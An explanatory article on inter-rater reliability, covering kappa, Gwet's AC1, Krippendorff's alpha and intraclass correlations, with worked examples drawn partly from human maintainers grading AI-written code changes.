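# Inter-rater reliability when experts and contractors score open-ended work

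## What does it mean for graders to agree?

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different people, working independently, give the same piece of work the same grade. It matters when two teachers mark one essay, when two doctors read one scan, and when companies that build or test AI systems pay people to judge a system's output. A grader is a person who scores or judges a piece of work. Other writers say rater, judge, annotator, labeller or reviewer, mostly for the same role. A submission is one piece of work to be graded, whether a student, an engineer or a computer program produced it.

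Graders rarely disagree on a multiple-choice test, because an answer key settles every mark and a machine can apply it. Work is open-ended when many answers would be acceptable and no key lists them. Testing specialists use the related term "constructed-response" for tasks in which the test taker produces an answer instead of picking one. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) in the United States gives essays, mathematical proofs and network repairs among its examples. The two terms don't match exactly, because some constructed responses can be scored with a key. Livingston's *Constructed-Response Test Questions*, for example, describes a program that marks algebra by checking whether the student's formula is equivalent to the right one. An essay has no key, so scoring it takes judgement, and two scorers can reach different marks.

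Most coding tasks have no answer key. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, shows two answers to one request. An open-source project wanted a function that extracts part of a text, counting characters as a reader sees them, so that an emoji counts once even if the computer stores it as several units. The human developer wrote a loop that collects the wanted characters one at a time. An AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps on its own) first listed every point where one character ends and the next begins, then extracted the whole passage at once. It also added checks that reject input of the wrong type. A third programmer would have written something different. Reviewers might disagree about whether the extra checks make the code better or just add clutter.

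### Why people grade at all

Software developers can use automated tests in place of an answer key. These tests run the new code on chosen inputs and compare what it produces with the expected output. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified grades AI-written code this way. Tests run quickly, developers can reuse them on every new system, and the result does not depend on who is grading.

An automated test covers only what its writer managed to express as a test. It cannot easily establish whether the documentation makes sense, whether the next programmer will be able to read the code, or whether the change follows the project's conventions. METR gives the example of documentation, which is hard to write a test case for because it is free-form prose. Developers also train AI systems partly on tasks with automatic scoring, so the systems might become better at what tests can check than at what they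 cannot. An evaluation that used only tests would then overrate how useful the systems are to the people who have to work with the code.

Human grades also serve as the reference for automatic graders. Livingston describes an essay-scoring program at ETS, the American testing organisation where he worked, built to predict the score an expert human would assign. Its operators first needed a large sample of essays that humans had scored. Likewise, before a developer relies on a language model's grades today, someone has to compare them with human grades, and the comparison is only as good as the human grades.

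### What a grade looks like

The simplest grade for the text-cutting function is pass or fail. A programmer submits a change to a shared project as a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, either merges it into the main version or asks for revisions. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers made this decision hypothetically for changes written by AI agents.

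The same maintainers also estimated, from 0 to 100%, how close each change was to something they would merge. A scale distinguishes a change that lacks one paragraph of documentation from one that does not work, whereas both would get the same "request changes" verdict. It is also harder to use, because graders have to decide what 70% of a mergeable change looks like, and two graders may well decide differently.

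In a pairwise comparison, the grader judges which of two submissions is better instead of scoring each one. The grader would see the human's function and the agent's side by side and pick one, so nobody has to define what a score of 70% means. But the better function may still be unfit to merge, and the result of the comparison alone won't show that.

Graders often work from a rubric, a set of written criteria for what to look for and how to turn it into a score. Livingston distinguishes analytic from holistic scoring. In analytic scoring, the rubric lists features and the points for each. In holistic scoring, the grader reads the whole submission and gives it a single mark, guided by a description of each score level and some sample answers. METR's 2025 exercise was analytic. Its reviewers asked five yes-or-no questions about each change: whether the core function was missing or wrong, whether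 the tests were inadequate, whether the documentation was inadequate, whether the formatting was wrong, and whether the code had some other fault, such as being hard to read or maintain. A change counted as complete only if every answer was no. Even these simple questions require judgement, because two competent programmers can disagree about whether code is hard to read.

### Who the graders are

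People often confuse what a grader knows with how they are paid. An expert is a grader with professional skill in the field of the work. A contractor is a grader hired by the hour or by the task, who may be a senior engineer or may never have written code. Crowdworkers are contractors recruited through an open online platform, usually without training in the field.

A grader can be both an expert and a contractor, as METR's maintainers were. They were active maintainers of the open-source projects whose code they judged, so they were about as expert as a grader of that code can be. They were also contractors, whom METR paid by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality. Reporting only that "contractors graded the outputs" would therefore leave out their expertise, which is the more important part of the description.

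Expertise in a field is also different from experience in grading, so a distinguished engineer who has never used a rubric is still a beginner. In *Constructed-Response Scoring*, McClellan (2010), who then led research on human scoring at ETS, treats knowledge of the subject as necessary but not sufficient. Someone with a degree in English knows what good writing is, but still has to learn how a particular rubric separates a 3 from a 4, and to apply it the same way to the two-hundredth essay as to the first.

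### Agreeing and being right

Reliability is how far scores would stay the same if someone repeated the grading, while validity is how far they measure the intended quality. Scores can easily be reliable without being valid.

Suppose two graders each pass or fail ten code changes based on how tidy the formatting looks, without running the code. Six changes look tidy and four look scruffy, so both graders pass the same six and fail the same four. They agree on all ten. But two of the tidy changes contain a bug that loses the last character of the text, and one of the scruffy changes works and should have passed. Both graders are wrong about the same three changes, and you couldn't tell from their agreement. A third grader who did run the code would disagree with them on those three, and so would look like the unreliable one.

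"Raters can agree and both be wrong in the same way," McClellan says. In her extreme example, examiners measure every candidate's height very consistently but learn nothing about how well any of them writes.

Validity does depend on reliability. If a grade is determined mostly by who gave it, it cannot contain much information about the work, so McClellan holds that an unreliable test cannot be valid. Both properties come in degrees, so it is safer to say that reliability limits validity. The noisier the grades, the less well they can measure anything, however sensible the rubric.

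AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), the reliability chapter of the standards that American testing bodies publish jointly, counts variation in scores among qualified graders as a source of error. This convention assumes that each submission deserves one particular score. The assumption is hard to avoid for an exam, because two candidates with identical answers should not get different results depending on who grades them. It fits less well when two good engineers hold different but defensible views of a code change.

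The standards' chapter on *Validity* applies validity to a use of the scores, not to the test itself, so each interpretation of a score needs its own evidence. A maintainer's verdict on an agent's single attempt is good evidence about whether the project could accept that attempt as it stands. It is much weaker evidence about what the agent could do after a round of feedback, which a human developer would normally get, so METR does not treat its maintainers' rejections as proof of a fundamental limit in the agents.

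### The same grader, the same score, the same order

A grader may score the same work differently on two occasions. NCME uses the term intra-rater reliability for how closely a single grader's repeated scores of the same work match. To measure it, an organiser might give a grader twenty code changes in March and the same twenty, in a different order, in May. Because the code has not changed, any difference in the marks comes from the grader, who may have been tired or whose standard may have drifted. The gap has to be long enough for the grader to forget the first marks, or the exercise measures memory. Low intra-rater reliability also makes agreement between graders harder, because colleagues can hardly match marks that the grader cannot reproduce.

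*Reliability and measurement error*, course material from the University of California, San Francisco, requires consistent results whether there is one observer or several. It distinguishes random disagreement, which has no pattern, from systematic disagreement, which tends to run in one direction. When disagreement is systematic, we have to ask what "the same grade" means. In the following invented example, two graders score five code changes, each out of ten.

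| Code change | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 7 |
| Second | 8 | 6 |
| Third | 6 | 4 |
| Fourth | 5 | 3 |
| Fifth | 3 | 1 |

Graders A and B never give the same score, but they rank the five changes in the same order. Whether the difference in scores is a problem depends on what the scores are for. Either grader's scores are enough to identify the best change. But if a project merges every change that scores 6 or more, it would merge three using A's scores and only two using B's.

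Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, uses "consensus" for graders giving the same score and "consistency" for their scores differing in a predictable way. When graders are only consistent, a simple correction may be enough, such as adding two points to every score B gives. But Stemler cautions that graders may also differ in how much of the scale they use, which a flat correction doesn't fix. Stemler also notes that when the quality being scored has an objective meaning, it may not be acceptable for graders to each use their own version of the scale. If a 6 is supposed to mean "safe to release", somebody has to establish which of the two graders is using it correctly.

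Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, set out to clarify the distinction between reliability and agreement, but Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, still find that researchers often use the two words interchangeably. They strictly define agreement as the degree to which scores are identical, and reliability as how well a measurement distinguishes one submission from another, which depends on how widely the scores vary. NCME defines inter-rater reliability as consistency in rank order. By that definition, graders A and B have perfect inter-rater reliability even though they never give the same score. A claim that human grades had "high inter-rater reliability" therefore means little until the reader knows which of these the writer measured.

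Stemler insists that an agreement figure applies only to particular judges using a particular instrument at a particular time. Even if two engineers applied a rubric the same way last year, the next two may not, so each new study has to measure agreement again.

The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of submissions to which two graders give the same grade. If two maintainers review the same 20 changes and reach the same verdict on 17 of them, their percent agreement is 85%. For pairwise comparisons, it is the share of pairs in which both graders picked the same winner. Percent agreement is easy to calculate and understand, and Stemler gives 70% or more as a typical guideline for acceptable agreement. On a numeric scale, though, it counts a 6 and a 7 as a disagreement just as it does a 1 and a 10. A fair measure also has to correct for chance, because two graders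 who each passed 90% of changes at random would still agree on about 82% of them, which is above the guideline.

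## How much of the agreement is luck?

How often two graders would agree by chance depends on how often each says yes. In 1990 Barrett and colleagues asked a panel whether past caesarean sections had been appropriate, and pairs of members agreed on 60% to 82.5% of the cases. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of course notes, points out that chance alone would produce 50% agreement if each reviewer called half the operations appropriate, and 68% if each called 80% appropriate. Without knowing how often each member called an operation appropriate, a reader can't tell how much of the panel's agreement was luck.

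### Cohen's kappa

*A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960), by the psychologist Jacob Cohen, introduced what became the most widely used correction for chance agreement. His coefficient, kappa, is the graders' agreement above the level expected by chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement above that level.

Suppose two graders, Ana and Ben, each accept or reject the same 100 pull requests, about half of which are good enough to merge.

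| Mixed batch | Ben accepts | Ben rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana accepts | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Ana rejects | 7 | 43 | 50 |
| Total | 49 | 51 | 100 |

Ana and Ben agree on 42 acceptances and 43 rejections, so their observed agreement is 85%. The next step is to work out how often they would agree if each kept their own acceptance rate but their decisions had nothing to do with each other. Ana accepts 50% of the requests and Ben accepts 49%. By chance they would both accept 24.5% (0.50 × 0.49) and both reject 25.5% (0.50 × 0.51), which makes 50% in all. Perfect agreement would be 50 points better than chance. Ana and Ben did 35 points better, so kappa is 35/50, or 0.70. In general:

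kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means the graders agreed on everything. A kappa of 0 means they agreed as often as unrelated graders who gave each score at the same rates would, and a negative value means they agreed less often than that.

Ana and Ben now grade a strong batch, in which nearly all the requests are good.

| Strong batch | Ben accepts | Ben rejects | Total |
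|---|---|---|---|
| Ana accepts | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Ana rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The two raters again agree on 85% of the requests. But one accepts 90% of them and the other accepts 85%, so they would agree on 78% by chance alone (both accepting 76.5% and both rejecting 1.5%). Their actual agreement is 7 points above chance out of a possible 22, which gives a kappa of 0.32.

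### Why kappa drops when nearly everything passes

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this effect in 1990 in *High agreement but low kappa*. Statisticians call it the kappa paradox or the prevalence problem. Prevalence is the share of submissions that truly belong in a given category. The statistician Kilem Gwet gives a more extreme example in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). Two graders sort 125 cases into positive and negative. They both mark 118 cases positive and disagree on the other 7. Their agreement is 94.4%, but kappa is −0.02.

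The rejections in the strong batch explain the low kappa there. Ana rejected 10 requests, and Ben rejected only 5 of those. In the mixed batch, she rejected 50 and he rejected 43 of them. A developer whose work Ana has turned down would want to know how often Ben agrees with her rejections, which the 85% agreement figure doesn't show.

But Ana and Ben may have graded the strong batch as well as the mixed one, despite the low kappa. Suppose each of them gives the right verdict 92% of the time, on good and bad requests alike, and that their mistakes are independent. If half of 100 requests deserve acceptance, they should both accept about 43, both reject about 43 and disagree on the rest, which is nearly the result in the mixed batch. If 95 deserve acceptance, they should both accept about 80, both reject about 5 and disagree on about 15, which are the totals in the strong batch. The same accuracy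 would therefore give a kappa of 0.71 on one batch and 0.31 on the other. Gwet derives the general result that, when graders are equally accurate on both kinds of submission, percent agreement stays the same whatever the proportion of each kind, while kappa shrinks towards zero as either kind becomes rare.

The lower kappa, 0.31, still accurately reflects how poorly these grades separate good requests from bad ones in this batch. With 95 good requests and 5 bad ones, a grader who is right 92% of the time rejects about 4.6 of the bad requests and 7.6 of the good ones, so more than 60% of the rejections are mistakes. The figure misleads only readers who take it as a measure of the graders' skill or compare it with a kappa from a batch with a different pass rate.

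Feinstein and Cicchetti's second paradox is that kappa can be higher when one grader is consistently harsher than the other. Suppose that in the strong batch Ben had rejected all 15 of the disputed requests and Ana had accepted them all. Ana would then accept 95 requests and Ben 80. Observed agreement would still be 85%, but chance agreement would fall to 77% and kappa would rise slightly, to 0.35. This happens because Cohen's chance term uses each grader's own acceptance rate, and graders with different rates agree less often by chance.

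### Gwet's AC1, and the case against it

Gwet objects that Cohen's chance term treats every grade as a possible guess. In Gwet's model, graders give the right grade when they know it and otherwise choose between the two grades by a fair coin toss. Two graders can agree by luck only when at least one of them guesses, and they then agree half the time. Chance agreement is therefore half the share of submissions on which at least one grader guessed.

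Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the grades are spread. Coin-tossers accept about half of what they see. An even split is therefore compatible with a lot of guessing, while 95 acceptances in 100 leave little room for it. If p is the acceptance rate averaged over the two graders, Gwet puts the share of guesses at 4p(1 − p), which makes:

chance agreement for AC1 = 2p(1 − p)

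The rest of the formula is the same as kappa's. In the mixed batch, p is 0.495, chance agreement is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.70, the same as kappa. In the strong batch, p is 0.875, chance agreement falls to 0.22 and AC1 is 0.81, while kappa is 0.32. With more than two categories, the chance term is the sum of p(1 − p) over the categories, divided by the number of categories minus one. This term can never exceed 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) points out, whereas Cohen's can approach 1.

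Gwet tested AC1 and kappa on simulated data in which 95% of cases were in one category and two graders each guessed 5% of the time. Across samples of 20 to 100 cases, AC1 came within 1% of the true reliability on average, while kappa underestimated it by 32% to 39%.

Vach and Gerke (2023) point out in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is also the probability that two unrelated graders with acceptance rate p will disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which shrinks as the grades become more lopsided, so unrelated graders can score well. Two graders who each accept 90% of submissions at random have a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.78. Vach and Gerke also show that if both graders accept 90 submissions out of 100, they can disagree on at most 20. In that worst case, with 80% agreement, kappa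 is −0.11 and AC1 is still 0.76.

They aren't persuaded by the simulation either, because Gwet defined the "true" reliability within the same coin-tossing model he used to derive AC1, so AC1 would be expected to come closer to it.

I think the dispute turns on what careless graders do, and Gwet's careless grader is an odd one.

 

A code reviewer in a hurry is more likely to approve everything than to choose at random, but in Gwet's model a grader who guesses tosses a fair coin and rejects half of what they see. A long run of acceptances therefore counts as evidence of attention. Two graders who approved all 100 requests unread would have an AC1 of 1, while Cohen's kappa would be undefined because its formula would divide zero by zero. Even in the strong batch, graders who accepted requests independently at Ana's and Ben's rates would reach an AC1 of 0.72, so little of the 0.81 comes from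 Ana and Ben agreeing about particular requests.

When one grade dominates, kappa understates graders' skill and AC1 overstates their ability to tell good work from bad. Kappa is the safer of the two if the grading is meant to find failures. Publishing the full table of counts is better than reporting either coefficient alone, because readers can then check agreement on rejections. An organiser can also balance the batch by adding submissions that are likely to fail, which makes the two coefficients nearly equal.

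Some researchers use the Brennan-Prediger coefficient, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories instead of estimating it from the grades. The coefficient is 0.70 for both of Ana and Ben's batches. Gwet's handbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* also covers it, and an earlier edition notes that "prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa", or PABAK, is the same coefficient. It has a weakness similar to AC1's, since two graders who approve everything unread score a perfect 1.

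### Ordered grades, more graders and missing grades

Like percent agreement, plain kappa gives no credit for a near miss. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, let the analyst decide how serious each kind of disagreement is:

weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement / weighted chance disagreement)

Suppose two graders each reject 30 requests out of 100, send back 40 for revision and accept 30. They match on 66, are one step apart on 32 and are two steps apart on 2. By chance, they would be one step apart on 48 and two steps apart on 18. Linear weights count one step as 1 and two steps as 2, so the observed disagreement is 36, the chance disagreement is 84 and weighted kappa is 1 − 36/84, or 0.57. Quadratic weights count two steps as 4, which raises the observed disagreement to 40, the chance disagreement to 120 and weighted kappa to 0.67. Plain kappa on the same grades is 0.48. A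 weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the researchers report which weights they used.

AC2 is the weighted form of AC1. It gives full credit for a match and partial credit for a near miss, and its chance term is:

chance agreement for AC2 = W × (sum of p(1 − p) over all categories) / (q(q − 1))

Here q is the number of categories and W is the sum of all the credits in the grid of possible grade pairs. With half credit for grades one step apart, AC2 for the two graders above is 0.60. This is close to the linear weighted kappa of 0.57 because no single grade dominates.

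Joseph Fleiss extended chance correction to larger groups in 1971. Fleiss's kappa needs the same number of grades for every submission, but different people may supply them. For each submission, it takes the share of pairs of graders who agree. If r graders grade a submission and n of them choose a particular category:

agreement on one submission = (sum of n(n − 1) over all categories) / (r(r − 1))

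For Fleiss's kappa, observed agreement is the share of grader pairs that agree on a submission, averaged over all submissions. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all grades. Suppose three graders each judge the same 20 submissions. They all accept 10, all reject 4 and split two to one on 6, and 40 of their 60 grades are acceptances. In a two-to-one split, one of the three pairs agrees, so the submission counts as a third. Observed agreement is 80%, chance agreement is 56% (⅔ squared plus ⅓ squared) and kappa is 0.55.

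Gwet notes that Fleiss's kappa, despite its name, generalises William Scott's pi of 1955, which pools the graders' rates instead of keeping them separate as Cohen's kappa does. The difference between pi and Cohen's kappa is usually small. For Ana and Ben's strong batch, pi is 0.31 and Cohen's kappa is 0.32. Fleiss's kappa also has the prevalence problem.

Klaus Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

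alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

In the strong batch, Ana and Ben disagree on 15% of requests. If we put all 200 of their grades in one pile, 175 acceptances and 25 rejections, and drew two at random, the two would differ 22% of the time. This is the chance disagreement, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.22, or 0.32. For pass-or-fail grades from two graders, alpha is Scott's pi with a small upward correction, which *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* describes as almost insignificant once there are about ten submissions.

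Alpha is more useful when contractors in a pool each grade only part of the work, because it works with any number of graders and uses every submission that has at least two grades. The analyst can also choose how to measure the distance between two grades. In the earlier example, graders A and B differed by two points on each of five code changes. If the analyst treats the scores as labels, the graders never match and alpha is −0.05. If the analyst treats them as numbers and squares the difference, the observed disagreement is 4, the chance disagreement is 12.4 and alpha is 0.68. Like kappa, alpha is sensitive to prevalence, which helps explain how the same grades of student code can have a low alpha and a moderate AC2.

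### Where the labels and cut-offs come from

A kappa of 0.70 counts as substantial agreement under the labels that Richard Landis and Gary Koch suggested in 1977. They called values up to 0.20 slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* (2020) notes, but thought they would be a useful guideline. By these labels, Ana and Ben have substantial agreement on the mixed batch and only fair agreement on the strong one, although graders of constant skill could have produced both results.

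The labels are even less suitable for AC1, because Landis and Koch devised them for kappa and AC1 usually runs higher. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) applied them to AC1 anyway, and according to Vach and Gerke many researchers did the same. With these labels, switching from kappa to AC1 would move the strong batch from "fair" to "almost perfect" without any grade changing. AC1 has no established scale of its own, so *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* (2025), a study of markings in milk teeth, reported both AC1 and a form of kappa.

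Krippendorff's cut-offs come from content analysis, in which researchers sort text or broadcasts into categories. By this convention, researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard anything lower. The sensible minimum depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do, so it varies between studies.

Suppose half the submissions in a pass-or-fail batch deserve to pass, and the graders are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The alpha cut-offs of 0.800 and 0.667 then correspond to each grader being right about 95% and 91% of the time. But if 95% of the submissions deserve to pass, the same 95%-accurate graders would have an alpha of only about 0.43, and a researcher who followed the cut-offs would discard their grades.

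### How much a small sample can settle

Another 100 requests from the same source would give a somewhat different kappa. A 95% confidence interval describes this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The standard large-sample formula gives 0.56 to 0.84 for the mixed batch and 0.06 to 0.58 for the strong one. The second interval is nearly twice as wide because kappa is more sensitive to small changes in observed agreement when chance agreement is high. With chance agreement fixed at 78%, one extra percentage point of observed agreement raises kappa by about 0.045, compared with 0.02 when chance agreement is 50%.

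If the strong batch had only 20 requests in the same proportions, Ana and Ben would both accept 16, both reject 1 and disagree on 3. Kappa would still be 0.32, but the interval would run from −0.27 to 0.90, so we could conclude very little about how far their agreement exceeds chance.

Even that interval is probably too narrow. In Gwet's simulation with 20 cases, the usual formula put the variance of kappa at about a fifth of its real value on average. With 100 cases, the estimate was nearly right. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which recalculates kappa on thousands of new samples drawn at random, with replacement, from the original submissions, but it can't make up for missing evidence. When only one submission in 20 has two rejections, about 36% of the new samples won't include it.

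Software can also supply the wrong variance formula for a confidence interval. Fleiss's original formula assumes that graders agree no more than chance would predict, so it is valid for testing whether agreement is better than chance but not for calculating an interval around a kappa of 0.55. Gwet's *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* finds that researchers routinely misuse the formula, which SPSS and other packages include.

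Most confidence intervals allow for a new batch of submissions but assume the same graders, as Gwet points out in *Variance estimation of nominal-scale inter-rater reliability with random selection of raters* (2008). Even if Ana and Ben graded more requests, we still wouldn't know how much the agreement would change with different graders.

Researchers can choose the number of submissions in advance. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* (2024) used a published table to set a target of 59 scans, which would give a 90% chance of ruling out a kappa of 0.50 if the readers agreed as well as expected. When grades are lopsided, researchers need more submissions, or a sample that deliberately includes more submissions with the rare grades.

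The table below shows which coefficients suit common grading plans. For numeric scores, it includes the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between submissions. Some evaluations of AI systems, such as OpenAI's GDPval, use their own agreement formula instead.

| Type of grade | Number of graders | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|---|
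| Pass or fail, or unordered categories | Two | Cohen's kappa |
| Pass or fail, or unordered categories | Three or more, with the same number for each submission | Fleiss's kappa |
| Ordered levels | Two | Weighted kappa |
| Ordered levels | Three or more | Krippendorff's alpha with an ordinal distance |
| Numeric scores | Two or more | Intraclass correlation, or alpha with squared differences |
| Any type, with some grades missing | Two or more | Krippendorff's alpha |
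| Any type of category, with one grade dominant | Two or more | Kappa or alpha, with AC1 (unordered) or AC2 (ordered) beside it and the full counts |

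## How is agreement measured when graders give scores?

Two graders' scores can correlate perfectly even if the graders never give the same score. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which many people try first when grades are numbers, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. In the earlier example, grader B scored each of the five code changes two points lower than grader A, yet their correlation is 1. The calculation first subtracts each grader's own average from their scores, which removes the two-point difference before the scores are compared.

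The calculation also divides by the spread of each grader's scores. If a third grader, C, gave every change half of A's score, A and C would have a correlation of 1 too, even though C gives 4.5 to the change that A gives 9.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between submissions. It treats all the scores as measurements on one scale. In the version that counts any difference in scores as disagreement, the ICC is 0.74 for A and B and 0.35 for A and C.

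Medical researchers widely use the intraclass correlation coefficient. *A Systematic Review of Statistical Methods Used to Test for Reliability* (Zaki, Bulgiba and colleagues, 2013) found it in 25 of 42 studies of medical instruments, more than any other method. *Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) applied six versions of it to the same 24 ratings and got results from 0.17 to 0.91, depending on the version.

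### Splitting a score into its sources

Suppose a large pool of graders scores pull requests out of 20, and the average score is 12. We can write each score as a sum:

score = overall average + effect of the submission + effect of the grader + everything else

Suppose the average score is 12. If a pull request is 3 points better than average, its grader is 1 point harsher than most, and everything else adds 2 points, the score is 12 + 3 − 1 + 2 = 16. The grader's effect is their severity, a steady tendency to score lower than other graders (or higher, if the grader is lenient). "Everything else" includes the grader's reaction to this particular pull request, such as a dislike of its variable names, as well as slips and passing moods. When each grader scores each submission only once, nobody can separate that reaction from the slips and moods.

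Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If the sources are unrelated to each other, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores. The part due to one source is a variance component. The rest of this section uses these invented components:

| Source | Variance | Typical size in points (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 4 | 2.0 |
| Grader severity | 1 | 1.0 |
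| Everything else | 3 | 1.7 |
| Total | 8 | 2.8 |

The ICC for absolute agreement counts both severity and everything else as error:

absolute agreement = 4 / (4 + 1 + 3) = 0.50

Half the variance in single scores therefore comes from differences between the pull requests, and the rest comes from differences between graders and day-to-day variation in their grading. If we drew many random pairs of graders from the pool, had both graders in each pair score the same large batch, and pooled the scores without adjusting for grader severity, we should expect the paired scores to correlate at about 0.50.

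The ICC for consistency leaves severity out:

consistency = 4 / (4 + 3) = 0.57

Absolute agreement is the right measure when the project has a pass mark, but consistency is enough when one grader scores all the work and only its ranking matters.

If three graders score every pull request and the project uses their mean, their individual errors partly cancel. The error variance falls to a third, while the differences between pull requests stay the same size:

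absolute agreement of the mean = 4 / (4 + (1 + 3)/3) = 0.75

consistency of the mean = 4 / (4 + 3/3) = 0.80

So the same graders, working on the same pull requests, have an ICC of 0.50, 0.57, 0.75 or 0.80.

### Estimating the components

Researchers estimate the variance components from the scores, usually with analysis of variance, which compares how much the averages differ with how much variation is left over. In Shrout and Fleiss's data, four judges each rated the same six "targets", the paper's term for whatever is being rated. The analysis gives mean squares of 11.24 between targets, 32.49 between judges and 1.02 for the remaining variation.

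Each mean square includes leftover noise of 1.02, so we subtract that and then divide by the number of ratings per target (4) or per judge (6). The variance between targets is (11.24 − 1.02)/4, or about 2.6, and the variance between judges is (32.49 − 1.02)/6, or about 5.2. Absolute agreement for a single judge is the target variance divided by the sum of the target variance, judge variance and noise, which is 2.6/8.8, or 0.29. Consistency leaves the judge variance out of the sum, which gives 2.6/3.6, or 0.71 before rounding the inputs.

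These judges ranked the targets in much the same way, but differences in their severity account for about 60% of the total variance. A reader who saw only the 0.29 might replace the judges instead of adjusting for their severity, which would remove most of the error.

### Which form to use

Shrout and Fleiss base the choice of which form of the intraclass correlation to use on three decisions. The first is whether each submission has its own graders (a one-way design) or the same graders score everything (a two-way design). The second is whether differences in graders' severity matter. The third is whether people will use a single grader's score or the mean of several.

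McGraw and Wong (1996) reviewed the forms again in *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* and marked absolute agreement with an A and consistency with a C. Their notation and the earlier one are both still in use. The last column below gives the value for the invented pull requests, with k = 3 graders wherever the score is a mean.

| What the reader wants to know | 1979 notation | 1996 notation | Example |
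|---|---|---|---|
| How reliable is one score, if each submission has different graders? | ICC(1,1) | ICC(1) | 0.50 |
| How reliable is the mean, if each submission has different graders? | ICC(1,k) | ICC(k) | 0.75 |
| Could any one grader's score stand in for another's? | ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1) | 0.50 |
| Could the mean of one panel stand in for another panel's? | ICC(2,k) | ICC(A,k) | 0.75 |
| Does one grader see the same differences between submissions as another? | ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1) | 0.57 |
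| Does the mean of a panel show the same differences as another panel's? | ICC(3,k) | ICC(C,k) | 0.80 |

A one-way design can't separate graders' severity from other sources of error. A pull request might score badly because it drew three harsh graders, so agreement and consistency are the same in this design. But when the same graders scored everything, the one-way formula underestimates agreement. In the 1979 data, each of the four judges scored all six targets, so a judge's severity raised or lowered all the scores together and added nothing to the differences between targets. The one-way formula still subtracts severity from those differences, and gives 0.17 instead of 0.29, the correct figure for absolute agreement.

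Statisticians have disagreed about whether consistency should count as reliability. John Bartko argued in 1976 that it never should when the measurements come from human raters. Shrout and Fleiss disagreed, giving the example of a study in which one judge does all the rating and the researcher correlates the ratings with another variable. The judge's severity can't affect that correlation, so counting it as error would understate the ratings' reliability for that purpose.

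A related dispute concerns "fixed" and "random" graders. Graders are random if they represent a wider pool, and fixed if they are the only graders of interest. The 1979 paper pairs agreement with random graders and consistency with fixed ones. McGraw and Wong allowed every combination, which makes ten forms in all. Six formulas are enough to calculate them, according to *icc*, the manual entry for the ICC command in the statistics program Stata.

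Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat graders as fixed. The graders in a study are almost never the only people who could have done the work. Even the US Supreme Court has changing members and other possible candidates. If a study did include every possible grader, it would be unclear what its results generalised to. The argument applies well to hired graders, because different people will probably grade next month's batch.

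An ICC computed from two colleagues may not hold for a pool of contractors, even if the model treats graders as a random sample, because the colleagues were chosen for convenience.

Ten Hove and colleagues choose the form of the ICC based on how the scores will be used. In one example, a tool assesses how well trainee clinicians discuss future care with patients. In the study that tested the tool, two of six raters assessed each of 29 clinicians. In practice, a single rater will decide whether a clinician's skills are sufficient, so the right form is ICC(A,1), which measures absolute agreement for one rater, even though the researchers had two scores for each clinician.

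Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, propose that the researcher instead start by calculating all three single-score forms. If they are nearly equal, the graders probably don't differ much in severity. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, the graders do differ in severity, and the researcher should report both figures. This is a good way to detect a severity problem, but which figure matters for a particular decision still depends on how people will use the scores.

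### When each grader sees only part of the work

Large grading projects rarely fit either of the standard designs. For example, eight contractors might share the work, with three scoring each pull request, so that the graders only partly overlap from one pull request to the next.

Researchers sometimes analyse such data with a one-way form. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus*, for example, used one-way ICCs because not every rater received every audio clip. Ten Hove and colleagues consider a one-way analysis inappropriate when graders each score several submissions, because it ignores the information the data then contain about how severely each grader scores.

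They instead count part of the severity variance as error, in proportion to how little the graders overlap:

error for consistency = q × severity variance + (everything else / k)

Here k is the number of graders per submission, and q is 1/k minus an average over every pair of submissions. The value averaged is the number of graders the two submissions share, divided by the product of their numbers of graders. If the same graders score everything, q is 0 and severity cancels out. If no two submissions share a grader, q is 1/k and consistency equals agreement.

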